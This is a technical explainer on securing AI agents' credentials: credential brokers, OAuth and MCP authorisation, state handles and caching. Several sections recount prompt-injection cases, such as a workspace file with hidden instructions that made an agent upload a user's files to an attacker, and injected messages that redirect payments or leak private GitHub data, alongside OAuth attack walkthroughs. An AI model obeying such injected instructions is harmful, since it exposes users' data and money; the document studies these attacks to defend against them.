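The platform replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program uses its key to obtain a temporary access token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to exchange the key for the token themselves and store the token in the vault. Programs that compute a signature from their key don't work with this method, because they would sign with the placeholder.

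Docker, which makes container software, does something similar on the user's own machine. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy outside the sandbox overwrites the authorisation header of each matching request, and the agent sees only a dummy value. Third-party add-ons in the current format need the user's approval for the domains where they want to use a credential. But an add-on can opt out of masking for OAuth sign-ins, and the real access token then enters the sandbox. A team that relies on either platform therefore needs to check the platform's settings as well as its general design.

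### What Kenney and colleagues tested

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a broker does what it is supposed to do. They work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault.

The researchers ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox on 27 September 2026. In each, the code had access to one connector, the product's term for a stored connection to a service. They specified the expected result of every probe in advance.

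The first experiment used a connector for FRED, a public database of economic statistics. The code searched for credentials in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the places where containers usually mount secrets. It also tried two internal addresses from which programs on cloud servers can obtain credentials. It then called FRED, two unrelated services and three "echo" services. The echo services send back whatever they receive, which shows whether the vault attached a key to the wrong request.

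The second experiment used a GitHub connector. The code requested the signed-in user's details, which GitHub provides only to authenticated callers, and checked whether a credential was visible in the request it had prepared. It also repeated the environment scan and the calls to two echo services and one unrelated service.

All 16 scored probes gave the expected result. GitHub accepted the request and identified the user, although the code had never held a credential. None of the 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, the 12 file locations were empty, and the echo services received no key. The two cloud addresses didn't respond within six seconds.

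The call to FRED failed, and the researchers scored this separately from the 16 security probes. The vault was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the URL, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues present this as a configuration lesson, since the connector didn't work but nothing leaked. The failure also weakens the first experiment as evidence, because nothing in that run shows that the vault attached a credential to any request, and a vault that never attached one would pass the echo tests too. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because the vault authenticated one request and not the others.

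Sixteen hand-picked probes can't show how often the product fails. The researchers looked for known credential formats, so they could have missed others. They didn't test redirects, the renewal of access tokens or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over, and they didn't verify the vault's encryption or its separation of customers. They also used a fixed set of probes rather than a model under attack. The experiments therefore show only that code in this sandbox couldn't find the key in the places it looked. Kenney and colleagues suggest that the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against a system with the vault in place.

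### Limiting what a stolen credential is worth

Some credentials will leak anyway, through a badly configured broker or from files that predate it. Four measures limit the damage. A short lifetime makes a credential expire soon after it is issued, and a narrow scope restricts what it permits. Rotation replaces a credential at regular intervals, so that a copy nobody knows about stops working. Revocation cancels a credential immediately.

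Suppose a thief steals a credential at a random moment in its life. The thief can use it for

usable time = the shorter of (time until it expires) and (time until someone revokes it)

When stolen, an API key that lasts 90 days has 45 days left on average, and an access token that lasts an hour has 30 minutes. If the ticketing service allows 60 searches an hour and nobody notices the theft, the thief gets 64,800 searches with the average key and 30 with the average token. If the team notices after a day and revokes the credential, a thief with the key still gets 1,440 searches, while the token will have expired long before then. Short lifetimes matter most when detection is slow. But 30 searches may be enough to find one valuable password, so scope matters too.

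The calculation assumes that the thief can't get a replacement token. Someone who also steals the longer-lived credential used for renewal, or who controls the agent, can keep getting new access tokens.

A system can also tie an access token to the program that received it, so that a copy won't work anywhere else. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that does this and gives each sub-agent (an agent that handles part of another agent's task) only the permissions for its own part. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad credential. The size of this gap is not very informative, because the researchers chose the number of actions in the simulation and their employer sells a related product. Their tests also confirmed that a stolen token still works if the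 thief can impersonate the program.

Anthropic warns against relying only on narrowly scoped credentials. Choosing a scope involves guessing what a model can't do with limited access, and the guess may go out of date as models improve. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for moving credentials out of the sandbox.

A broker makes rotation easier because there is only one copy to replace, but the change may not reach running agents immediately. Anthropic rechecks stored credentials periodically during a session, so a replacement or deletion takes effect without a restart. With Docker, if a secret is shared across sandboxes, a running sandbox keeps the old value until the user recreates the sandbox. Docker also caches service credentials from an outside password manager for 55 minutes by default.

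A stolen copy of a secret keeps working until it expires or the service that issued it revokes it, even after the original is deleted from the vault.

### Theft and misuse

The main objection to brokers is that they prevent theft of a secret but not its misuse. An attacker who has manipulated the agent doesn't need the key if the agent can use it through the broker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a broker for healthcare agents, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent still gains access to the broker, though not to the raw credentials.

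*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this could happen. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify who is calling but cannot detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email. A broker that only attached the credential would have helped the payment go through.

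The objection seems correct, and the experiments on brokers do little to answer it. Jin and colleagues tested for unauthorised use but recorded none, either with their broker or with the two systems that lacked one, so the test can't show that the broker helped. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with excessive permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements of their own product, which makes the two small improvements more believable than the large one.

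Docker lets programs in the sandbox request signatures from a key on the user's machine for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. The programs can't copy the key, so a manipulated agent can't steal it this way, but the agent can still have things signed. Jin and colleagues rejected this arrangement because such misuse is hard to limit. Their broker runs the remote command itself, and only if the command fits an approved template.

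The usual response is to have the broker restrict where requests can go and what they can do, and to require a person's approval for consequential actions.

Restricting destinations is the easiest of these, but an attacker can still extract data through a permitted destination. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, in which a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the attacker didn't need to steal any of the user's credentials. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's own server was on the list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now accepts only requests from the agent that carry the access token issued to its session, and advises treating each permitted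 destination as permission to use everything the server offers.

Restricting operations means checking the values in each call. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three common toolkits for building agents and found that all of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular call is allowed. In one demonstration, the default software in LangChain, one of the toolkits, carried out a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The same call was blocked by ScopeGate, a small program that checks the account against a list written by the operator, limits the amount of any payment and refuses anything the rules don't cover.

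ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that spent 40 rounds revising its attempts in response to refusals, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. The tests had earlier exposed a bug that let a payment through when the amount was not a number. The results are encouraging for such a simple check, but a more persistent attacker might find a similar bug. The check also depends on the model being unable to change the rules, because if the model could add an account to the list, an injection could make it do so.

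Better models reduce the need for such a check but don't remove it. In tests with injections disguised as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Mellafe Zuvic warns that "containment is not a cure", since the model still attempts the action.

Human approval can catch an action that the rules allow but the user never wanted. It works only if the user reads the request, and Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for a few kinds of action, and Kenney and colleagues suggest transfers, deletions, publication, changes to permissions, bulk exports and expensive calls.

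These limits leave many risks uncovered. A payment rule can cap refunds at £50 and restrict them to known customers, but it can't verify that a customer is owed one. Our support agent may post only to the team's channel, but a malicious ticket could still cause it to include another customer's private details in the summary. Some jobs, such as researching a question on the open web, need destinations that nobody can list in advance. If the whole team shares one ticketing credential, the broker can't give a trainee less access than a manager unless it can identify which of them the agent is working for.

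## Authorising an agent to act for a user

OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, gives an agent a separate access token for each person it works for, so a ticketing service can distinguish a trainee from a manager. MCP's rules for remote servers are based on OAuth 2.1, a recent version of the standard.

### What OAuth does

Suppose a trainee wants the agent to read her tickets. She could give it her password, but the agent could then do anything she can do, and she could stop it only by changing the password. With OAuth, she types her password only on a login page she already trusts, where she approves a particular kind of access, such as reading tickets. The agent's software gets an access token that permits only that access, and she can withdraw it without changing her password.

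OAuth has four roles. The resource owner is the user, here the trainee. The client is the software that requests access, here the MCP client inside the host. The resource server holds the data, here the ticket server. The authorisation server signs the user in, prompts them for consent and issues access tokens. The ticketing company or the trainee's employer might run this server.

People often confuse the last two. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorisation server to a passport office, which establishes who someone is, and the MCP server to a bouncer, who still has to decide whether to let them in. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, so the MCP server needs to check more than whether the token is genuine.

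### How an MCP client gets an access token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current procedure. If the trainee's agent has never contacted the ticket server before, it goes like this:

1. The client sends its request without an access token. The ticket server refuses, and its reply gives the address of a metadata file and the scope that the request needs (the names are invented):

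   ```http
   HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
   WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
     resource_metadata="https://tickets.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
     scope="tickets:read"
   ```

2. The client downloads the file, which lists the authorisation servers that the ticket server accepts.
3. The client chooses one and downloads that server's own metadata, which includes the addresses for signing in and for collecting access tokens. It records the server's official name, called the issuer.
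4. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server.
5. The client generates a random value, the verifier, and computes a hash of it. It then opens the trainee's browser at the login page and passes along the hash, the scope and, in a field called `resource`, the address of the ticket server.
6. The trainee signs in and approves the request.
7. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the client with a temporary code. It should also include its issuer name, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
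8. The client sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` field directly to the authorisation server, which returns an access token. It may also return a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens later.
9. The client repeats its original request with the access token in a header. The ticket server checks the access token and runs the search.

The verifier protects the code on its way through the browser, where another program might intercept it. The login request contains only

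challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the verifier. Someone who steals the code therefore can't exchange it. This technique is called PKCE, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) tells clients to stop if the authorisation server's metadata doesn't show that it supports PKCE.

Identifying the client is hard because developers traditionally register an application with each service in advance, but any MCP client may need to connect to any MCP server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client should use an existing registration if it has one, and otherwise a Client ID Metadata Document. In the second case, the client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and the redirect addresses to which the authorisation server may send codes. An older method,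 dynamic client registration, lets a client submit these details and receive an identifier immediately.

Neither method shows that a client is trustworthy. A metadata document ties the client to a web domain, which an authorisation server can choose to trust or not. But desktop clients usually receive authorisation codes at an address on the user's machine, where another program can impersonate them. The authorisation server must therefore display the hostname of the redirect address on the consent page, and should add a warning if the address is local.

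The procedure is optional and doesn't apply to local servers that the host starts. The support team's chat server is one of these, so the procedure doesn't make its stored chat credential any safer.

### Why the server checks the audience

The `resource` field in the login request lets the authorisation server limit the access token to one service, called the token's audience. Suppose the team also connects its agent to a survey tool run by a small company, and that both the survey server and the ticket server accept access tokens from the employer's login service. When the trainee asks for survey results, the client sends the survey server a token issued for that server. A dishonest survey company, or an attacker who has broken into its server, can copy the token and present it to the ticket server.

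| What the ticket server checks | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The employer's login service, which it trusts | Pass |
| Expiry | 20 minutes left | Pass |
| User | The trainee, who has a ticketing account | Pass |
| Scope | `read`, a generic name that both services use | Pass |
| Audience | The survey server | Fail |

If a ticket server doesn't check which service an access token is meant for, it will hand over the trainee's tickets in response to a genuine token that she approved for a different service. Dissanayaka calls this audience confusion and describes it as the default outcome when nobody restricts the token's audience.

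The check works best if the authorisation server records the audience in the access token, but not all do. Clients must send the `resource` field even to authorisation servers that ignore it. If an access token doesn't name the ticket server, Model Context Protocol requires the ticket server to confirm in some other way that it is the intended recipient, or refuse the token. A developer who wants the connection to work may be tempted to accept the token anyway. The check also doesn't help if a thief copies an access token that was issued for the ticket server, which is one reason to keep token lifetimes short.

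### Why servers must not pass access tokens on

Many MCP servers are a thin layer over an existing service. To run a search, our ticket server may have to call the ticketing company's main programming interface (API), and the easiest way is to forward the access token the client sent. MCP forbids this, partly because it weakens rate limits and logs.

According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, the API may assume that the ticket server has validated the access token when the server has only forwarded it. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others. The guidance also notes that a server that only relays requests today may need its own security controls later, and these are easier to add if it has used separate access tokens from the start.

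The ticket server must instead act as an OAuth client and get a second access token for the API. The trainee's first access token then works only at the ticket server. This is safer, but the ticket server has to store a credential for each user's ticketing account, which makes it a more valuable target.

### The consent-cookie attack

An MCP server that connects clients to another company's API in this way is called a proxy, and it can become a confused deputy, using permission that a user gave to one client on behalf of another. Model Context Protocol lists four conditions, all of which the attack needs:

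- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the other company's authorisation server, whichever MCP client is asking.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- The other company's authorisation server stores a cookie in the user's browser after she first gives consent.
- The proxy doesn't ask for her consent to each new MCP client before it forwards her to that authorisation server.

Suppose the trainee has already used such a proxy to reach the ticketing service, so her browser has the cookie. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives their own address as the redirect address, and sends her a link that starts a sign-in for that client. If she clicks it, the proxy forwards her browser to the ticketing company's authorisation server, which recognises the proxy's client ID and the cookie and skips the consent page. The proxy then sends an authorisation code to the attacker's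 address. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can use the ticketing service as the trainee.

The ticketing company asked for consent only once, for the proxy as a whole. It can't tell the proxy's clients apart because they all use the same ID. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the sign-in and so already has the verifier.

To fix this, the proxy must obtain each user's consent itself. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before it forwards a user. For a new client, it must show a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the authorisation code. The proxy must also require the redirect address to match the registered one exactly.

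The proxy normally stores a random value, called the state, and checks that the same value comes back at the end of the sign-in. It must store this value only after the user has approved the client. Otherwise, an attacker could craft a link that bypasses the consent page.

Removing any of the four conditions stops this attack. But the proxy's operator doesn't control the other company's cookie, and may have to use a fixed client ID because that company offers no other kind. Per-client consent is therefore the most dependable remedy, although it relies on the trainee noticing that she doesn't recognise the client.

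### How the rules developed

MCP began mainly as a way to connect tools on the user's own machine, and its first version did not require authentication for remote servers. The maintainers have revised the authorisation rules four times since.

| Version | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No compulsory authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | Adds OAuth 2.1 and requires PKCE; recommends dynamic client registration |
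| June 2025 | Treats MCP servers as resource servers; requires the `resource` field and the audience check |
| November 2025 | Recommends Client ID Metadata Documents; lets clients request further scopes as they need them |
| July 2026 | Requires clients to check the issuer's name if it is present; ties client credentials to one issuer; deprecates dynamic client registration |

The March 2025 rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let an MCP server issue its own access tokens, and their main example assumed that it would. Someone who wanted to offer a ticket search might therefore have had to build a login system as well. The rules required servers to validate access tokens but didn't mention a token's audience (the server it is meant for), so the attack through the survey server was still possible.

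The June revision closed this gap. Model Context Protocol (2025) says the `resource` field is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Parecki (2025), a contributor to the revision, described the other main change as relieving MCP servers of issuing access tokens and handling user logins.

The July 2026 revision addresses a different problem, the mix-up attack. An MCP client may use many authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the client send that server an authorisation code issued by an honest server. The client can detect this if the reply containing the code also names the server that issued it.

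In May, Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate described this change as a requirement that clients validate the issuer's name. The final changelog requires them to validate it when it is present, and only recommends that authorisation servers send it. A client must reject a reply without the name only if the authorisation server has advertised that it sends one. The check therefore doesn't protect users of authorisation servers that neither send the name nor advertise that they do. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

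The final changelog also deprecates dynamic client registration, which the May announcement did not list as deprecated. The project plans to remove it eventually, but its policy guarantees at least twelve months' notice, so it will remain until at least July 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers can also be slow to adopt new versions. According to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026), the June 2025 rules were still more widely implemented in January 2026 than the November 2025 rules.

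### What researchers found on real servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, examined how well servers follow such rules. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

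| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed access token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked at a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations, so the first row doesn't mean that 40% of remote servers expose private data. However, one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected to it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

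The figures may also count some services more than once, because the researchers removed duplicates only by network address and port at this stage. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as redundant. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, which may be better or worse protected.

In the second part of the study, the researchers looked for flaws in how servers use OAuth. They started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, because they couldn't automate the tests if they had to register by hand. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly and servers restricted to a company's own staff, which left 119.

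The researchers connected to these servers with GitHub Copilot in VS Code and recorded the traffic. Their software reconstructed each complete sign-in, looked for missing protections, and sent altered requests to see whether the server accepted them. It flagged 379 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have exposed a real user's data.

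| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 (95.8%) |
| The server doesn't enforce PKCE properly | 81 (68.1%) |
| The consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 (60.5%) |
| The server accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) |
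| PKCE covers the connection to the MCP server but not the one to the service behind it | 12 (10.1%) |
| An attacker can alter the return address stored in the state value | 7 (5.9%) |
| A code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) |
| The state value is missing or predictable | 3 (2.5%) |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, but this result depends heavily on the sample. The study tested only servers that advertised open registration, and the most common flaw is that registration is too open. MCP itself recommended dynamic registration in March 2025, and a client that runs as a website needs a redirect address on the public internet, so a server can't refuse all such addresses without excluding those clients. To exploit overly open registration, an attacker also has to persuade a user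 to follow a link and complete the sign-in.

At least 102 of the servers (85.7%) failed to enforce PKCE or to show the redirect address on the consent page. These failures are harder to excuse because neither follows from open registration. One server that lets AI tools edit documents accepted an altered redirect address and didn't require PKCE. Together, these flaws allowed an attacker who lured a user into signing in to take over the account. The researchers obtained nine CVE identifiers, the standard labels for publicly known vulnerabilities, and seven of them concern open registration.

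Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers require PKCE, restrict redirect addresses and move to Client ID Metadata Documents. They treat the November 2025 rules as current, so their study can't show whether the July 2026 revision has helped. It also doesn't show how servers without dynamic registration perform, including services whose developers approve each client by hand.

### A flaw in the official Python SDK

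The client can also have security flaws. Many developers build MCP clients with the project's official Python software development kit (SDK), a library that handles sign-in. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that the SDK didn't always check the information it received from an MCP server about where to sign in.

A malicious MCP server could exploit this by naming an authorisation server that the attacker ran, or by supplying metadata that named the user's real authorisation server but gave the attacker's address for collecting access tokens. The client then sent the attacker its client secret (a long-lived password that identifies the application), the authorisation code and the PKCE verifier. Because the attacker had the verifier, PKCE did not protect the code. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw,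 showed in a test that an attacker could exchange the stolen values for a valid access token at the real authorisation server.

If a user was present, she still had to approve the sign-in, but the login page was genuine, so she had no reason to be suspicious. Unattended clients needed no approval. The flaw therefore has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 for unattended clients and 6.5 for interactive ones.

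The July 2026 rules already prohibited the second trick. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires a client to reject metadata if it names a different issuer from the one the client used to find the metadata. The SDK's release notes announced the missing checks on 7 September, almost six weeks after the rules came out.

The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and the fixes are in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. Upgrading is enough to protect interactive clients, but unattended clients remain vulnerable until the developer also names the issuer that the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default, so a developer could easily install the update and remain exposed.

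The maintainers also advise developers to clear stored client registrations once, because old ones aren't tied to an issuer. Anyone whose client may have connected to an untrusted server should change the client secret and revoke its access tokens. MCP servers built with the SDK aren't affected, and neither are clients that attach their own access tokens.

### Valid permissions that are too broad

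An agent can leak private data even if every authorisation check works. In Invariant Labs' 2025 GitHub demonstration, a stranger's issue led an agent to publish a developer's private material. If the developer had authorised the agent through MCP's current procedure, the access token would have come from the right issuer, had the right audience and covered both the public and the private project, because the developer had approved access to both. GitHub's server would have had no reason to refuse the agent's requests to read the issue, read the private project and write to the public one, since the agent had permission for each. The leak came from doing all three in the same task.

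A scope can't easily prevent this, because the server applies it to each request separately. It can allow an agent to write to public projects, but it can't include a condition such as "unless the agent has read something private". Enforcing that condition would require software that tracks what the agent has read. A simpler solution is to give the agent an access token for the public project alone. A stranger's issue could still manipulate the agent, but the token would give the agent nothing private to publish.

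The Model Context Protocol (MCP) encourages narrow permissions. If the trainee's agent can only read tickets and tries to close one, the ticket server should refuse and name the required scope, and the client can prompt her to approve it. But under MCP the client should also combine the new scope with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. The agent's access therefore tends to grow, and if she lets it close one ticket in March, it may still be able to close tickets in June.

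Permissions can also start out too broad. If a server doesn't specify the scope for a first request, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but whether it does depends on the server's developer.

Users give consent when OAuth grants access, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls that they did not expect. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth can confirm that a grant is valid, but "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." If each project had required a separate access token, the developer in the GitHub case would have had to sign in again to give the agent access to the private project, and might have wondered why a question about public issues needed it.

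## Separating users' state on tool servers

An access token identifies the user behind a call, but a tool server that stores data between calls also has to find the right data for that user. For example, our support team orders replacement parts through a shop's MCP server. A trainee's agent adds a cable to a basket in one call and checks out in another, so the server stores the basket under a key and looks for that key in each request. If the server accepts a manager's key from the trainee's agent, the trainee could see the manager's order, including the customer's address, or pay for it by mistake.

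### Sessions before July 2026

Under the November 2025 revision of MCP, the key was often a session identifier. The client first sent an `initialize` request to agree on a protocol version with the server. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client then had to put in a header of every later request. The opening exchange was compulsory but the identifier was optional, as Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*. With a session, adding the cable looked roughly like this (with invented values and without the routine headers):

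```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Mcp-Session-Id: 7c1f0a52-93be-4d07

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"add_item","arguments":{"sku":"cable"}}}
```

Nothing in the arguments says which basket to use. The server works that out from the header, which the model never sees.

This was unreliable because MCP never defined how long a session lasts. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so a basket would be lost before checkout. Most desktop programs kept one session from launch until they closed, so all conversations in a program shared one basket. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes how instructions from one conversation can influence another in this way, even without an attacker.

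A session also gave the agent only one instance of each kind of state. If several sub-agents are shopping for one order, they should share a basket, but each needs its own browser. If they shared a session, they would interfere with each other's browsing, and if they used separate sessions, the items would end up in separate baskets.

Some software also treated the session identifier as proof of identity. *PYSEC-2026-3482* (July 2026), an advisory from the vulnerability database OSV, describes this flaw in MCP's official Python SDK. When a request arrived with a session identifier, the SDK handled it without checking that the same user had created the session. Somebody with a valid access token of their own could therefore send commands in another user's session, and on the newer of the two affected connection types they could also read the results. The identifiers were random, so an attacker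 first had to obtain one, for example from a log. OSV gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

Version 1.27.2 of the SDK records who created each session and answers anyone else as if the session didn't exist. However, the recorded creator may be the client software rather than the person using it. If hundreds of people use the same hosted application, they may all share one OAuth client, so the server must also compare their user identities to keep them apart. The official Ruby SDK also had a session hijacking flaw, which its developers fixed in version 0.9.2, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026).

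### The same call without a session

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the opening exchange and the session identifier. The same call now looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: add_item

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{
   "name":"add_item",
   "arguments":{"basket_id":"bsk_a1b2c3","sku":"cable"},
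   "_meta":{ ... }}}
```

The client now sends the protocol version and its capabilities in `_meta` (shortened here) with every request, instead of only once. The two new headers help gateways route the call. The arguments now identify the basket by `basket_id`, a state handle that the server issued earlier.

This makes a large service easier to run. A company with several copies of its server used to have to send each client back to the copy that held its session, or give all the copies a shared session store. Now any copy can handle any request if it can reach the stored baskets.

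Few developers had to redesign their servers. Alexander cites a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. Of these, 90% made no reference of their own to session identifiers, and only 2.5% used them to store application state. The flaws in session handling still matter, though, because older software will be around for a while. Vaswani notes that a developer who still needs sessions for old clients has to run the old request handler alongside the new one.

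### A shopping basket, step by step

With handles, the trainee's order goes like this:

1. The agent calls `create_basket`. The server creates an empty basket, stores it and returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3` in the tool result.
2. The model reads the handle in its context and copies it into the `add_item` call.
3. The server verifies the access token, takes the trainee's identity from it, and looks for a basket with this handle that belongs to her.
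4. The server adds the cable. The agent later passes the same handle to `checkout`, and the server makes the same check again.

A careless developer could leave out half of the third step. The difference is small in code:

```python
# Unsafe: anyone with the handle gets the basket
basket = baskets[basket_id]

# Safe: the user's identity comes from the verified access token
basket = baskets[(user_id, basket_id)]
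```

| Who calls, and with which handle | Server looks up the handle alone | Server looks up user and handle |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee, with her own handle | Opens her basket | Opens her basket |
| A manager, with the trainee's handle | Opens the trainee's basket | Refuses |
| The trainee, after the model miscopies her handle into a stranger's | Opens the stranger's basket | Refuses |
| A thief with the trainee's access token and handle | Opens her basket | Opens her basket |

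The Model Context Protocol calls the attack in the second row "state handle hijacking" and forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing state under the key `<user_id>:<handle>`. The user ID must come from the access token, because an attacker could put any ID in an argument.

Strict ownership does stop users from handing work to a colleague by passing on a handle, a use that Alexander advertises. If the server stores the basket under the trainee's name alone, the manager can't open it even with the trainee's permission. Alexander compares handles to the identifiers in Google Docs links, which people can post anywhere because Google checks each reader against a list of permitted users. A shop that wants shared baskets needs a similar list.

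Some servers don't authenticate their users at all, so the handle is the only thing they can check. Alexander advises these servers to generate handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and make them expire. The handle in our example would be far too short. If each of its last six characters can be a lowercase letter or a digit, there are

36⁶ ≈ 2.2 billion possible handles,

and somebody making 1,000 guesses a second would get through them all in 25 days. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which puts guessing out of the question. Randomness is no help once the handle has leaked, and handles are likely to turn up in chat logs and in the prompts of sub-agents.

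The model can also lose a handle if the host summarises a long conversation and drops the tool result that contained it. The agent then can't reach the basket. Alexander suggests that servers offer a tool for listing what the user has created, and state the expiry time in the tool's description, where the model can read it.

### State that passes through the client

Sometimes a server needs more information from the user partway through a call. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes how servers used to send the question while the original call stayed open. Under the July 2026 rules, the server ends the call with a list of questions and, if needed, a string called `requestState` that records its progress. The client collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers and any `requestState` string, so the server doesn't have to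 store anything between the two calls.

The announcement of the release candidate by Model Context Protocol illustrates this with a server that asks, "Delete 3 files?" The `requestState` in the example looks scrambled, but it is only in base64, a reversible encoding, and it decodes to

```json
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
```

Anyone who controls the client can read and change the state that the server sends to it. If the server trusted whatever came back, a user could approve deleting three files and the client could return a list of different files, possibly another user's.

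Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker had written it. If the string affects what the server does or whose data it touches, the server has to be able to detect changes. One way is to compute a tag with a key that only the server knows:

tag = HMAC(key, requestState)

The server sends the HMAC tag with the string and recomputes it when the client returns both. If the client has altered the string, the tags won't match and the server must reject the request. HMAC leaves the string readable, so a server that puts confidential data in it should use authenticated encryption, which also hides the contents.

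A matching tag proves that the server issued the string, but not that it did so for this user or this call. The server can address this by including the user's identity, the details of the call and an expiry time in the data it computes the tag from. The official Python SDK does some of this automatically. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the SDK seals each string before it leaves and verifies it on return.

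### Cached lists

A client can save time by keeping a copy of a server's tool list. With sessions this was risky, because a server was allowed to change its list within a session, so the client had to fetch the list again for each new session. If an agent started 20 sub-agents, each with its own session on five servers, it could need 100 requests to learn which tools existed, compared with five requests without sessions.

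A copy can also reach the wrong person, particularly if a gateway keeps it for many users. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to label tool lists, and certain other results, with a lifetime in milliseconds and a cache scope. (This has nothing to do with the scope of an access token.) The lifetime, `ttlMs`, determines how long a copy counts as fresh:

current time < time received + `ttlMs`

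The cache scope is either "public" or "private". Any client or gateway may serve a public result to anyone, even if the server required an access token for the original request. A private result may be reused only in the same authorisation context, and a different access token requires a separate cache.

If the shop's server offers a refund tool only to managers, its tool list depends on who asks and should be labeled private. If the developer labels it public, a gateway may show the manager's list to the trainee. She still shouldn't be able to issue refunds, because the server must check permission on every call to the tool, whatever the cache scope. The same mistake is worse with MCP's `resources/read`, which returns a document's contents, because those contents need protecting and the gateway may return them without contacting the server.

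Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* gives the official Python SDK's default as private with a lifetime of zero, so nothing is shared unless a developer chooses to share it. These caching rules don't cover the results of ordinary tool calls, such as a ticket search. If the whole support team uses one access token, the private label doesn't separate its members, because they all share one authorisation context.

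### The argument over visible state

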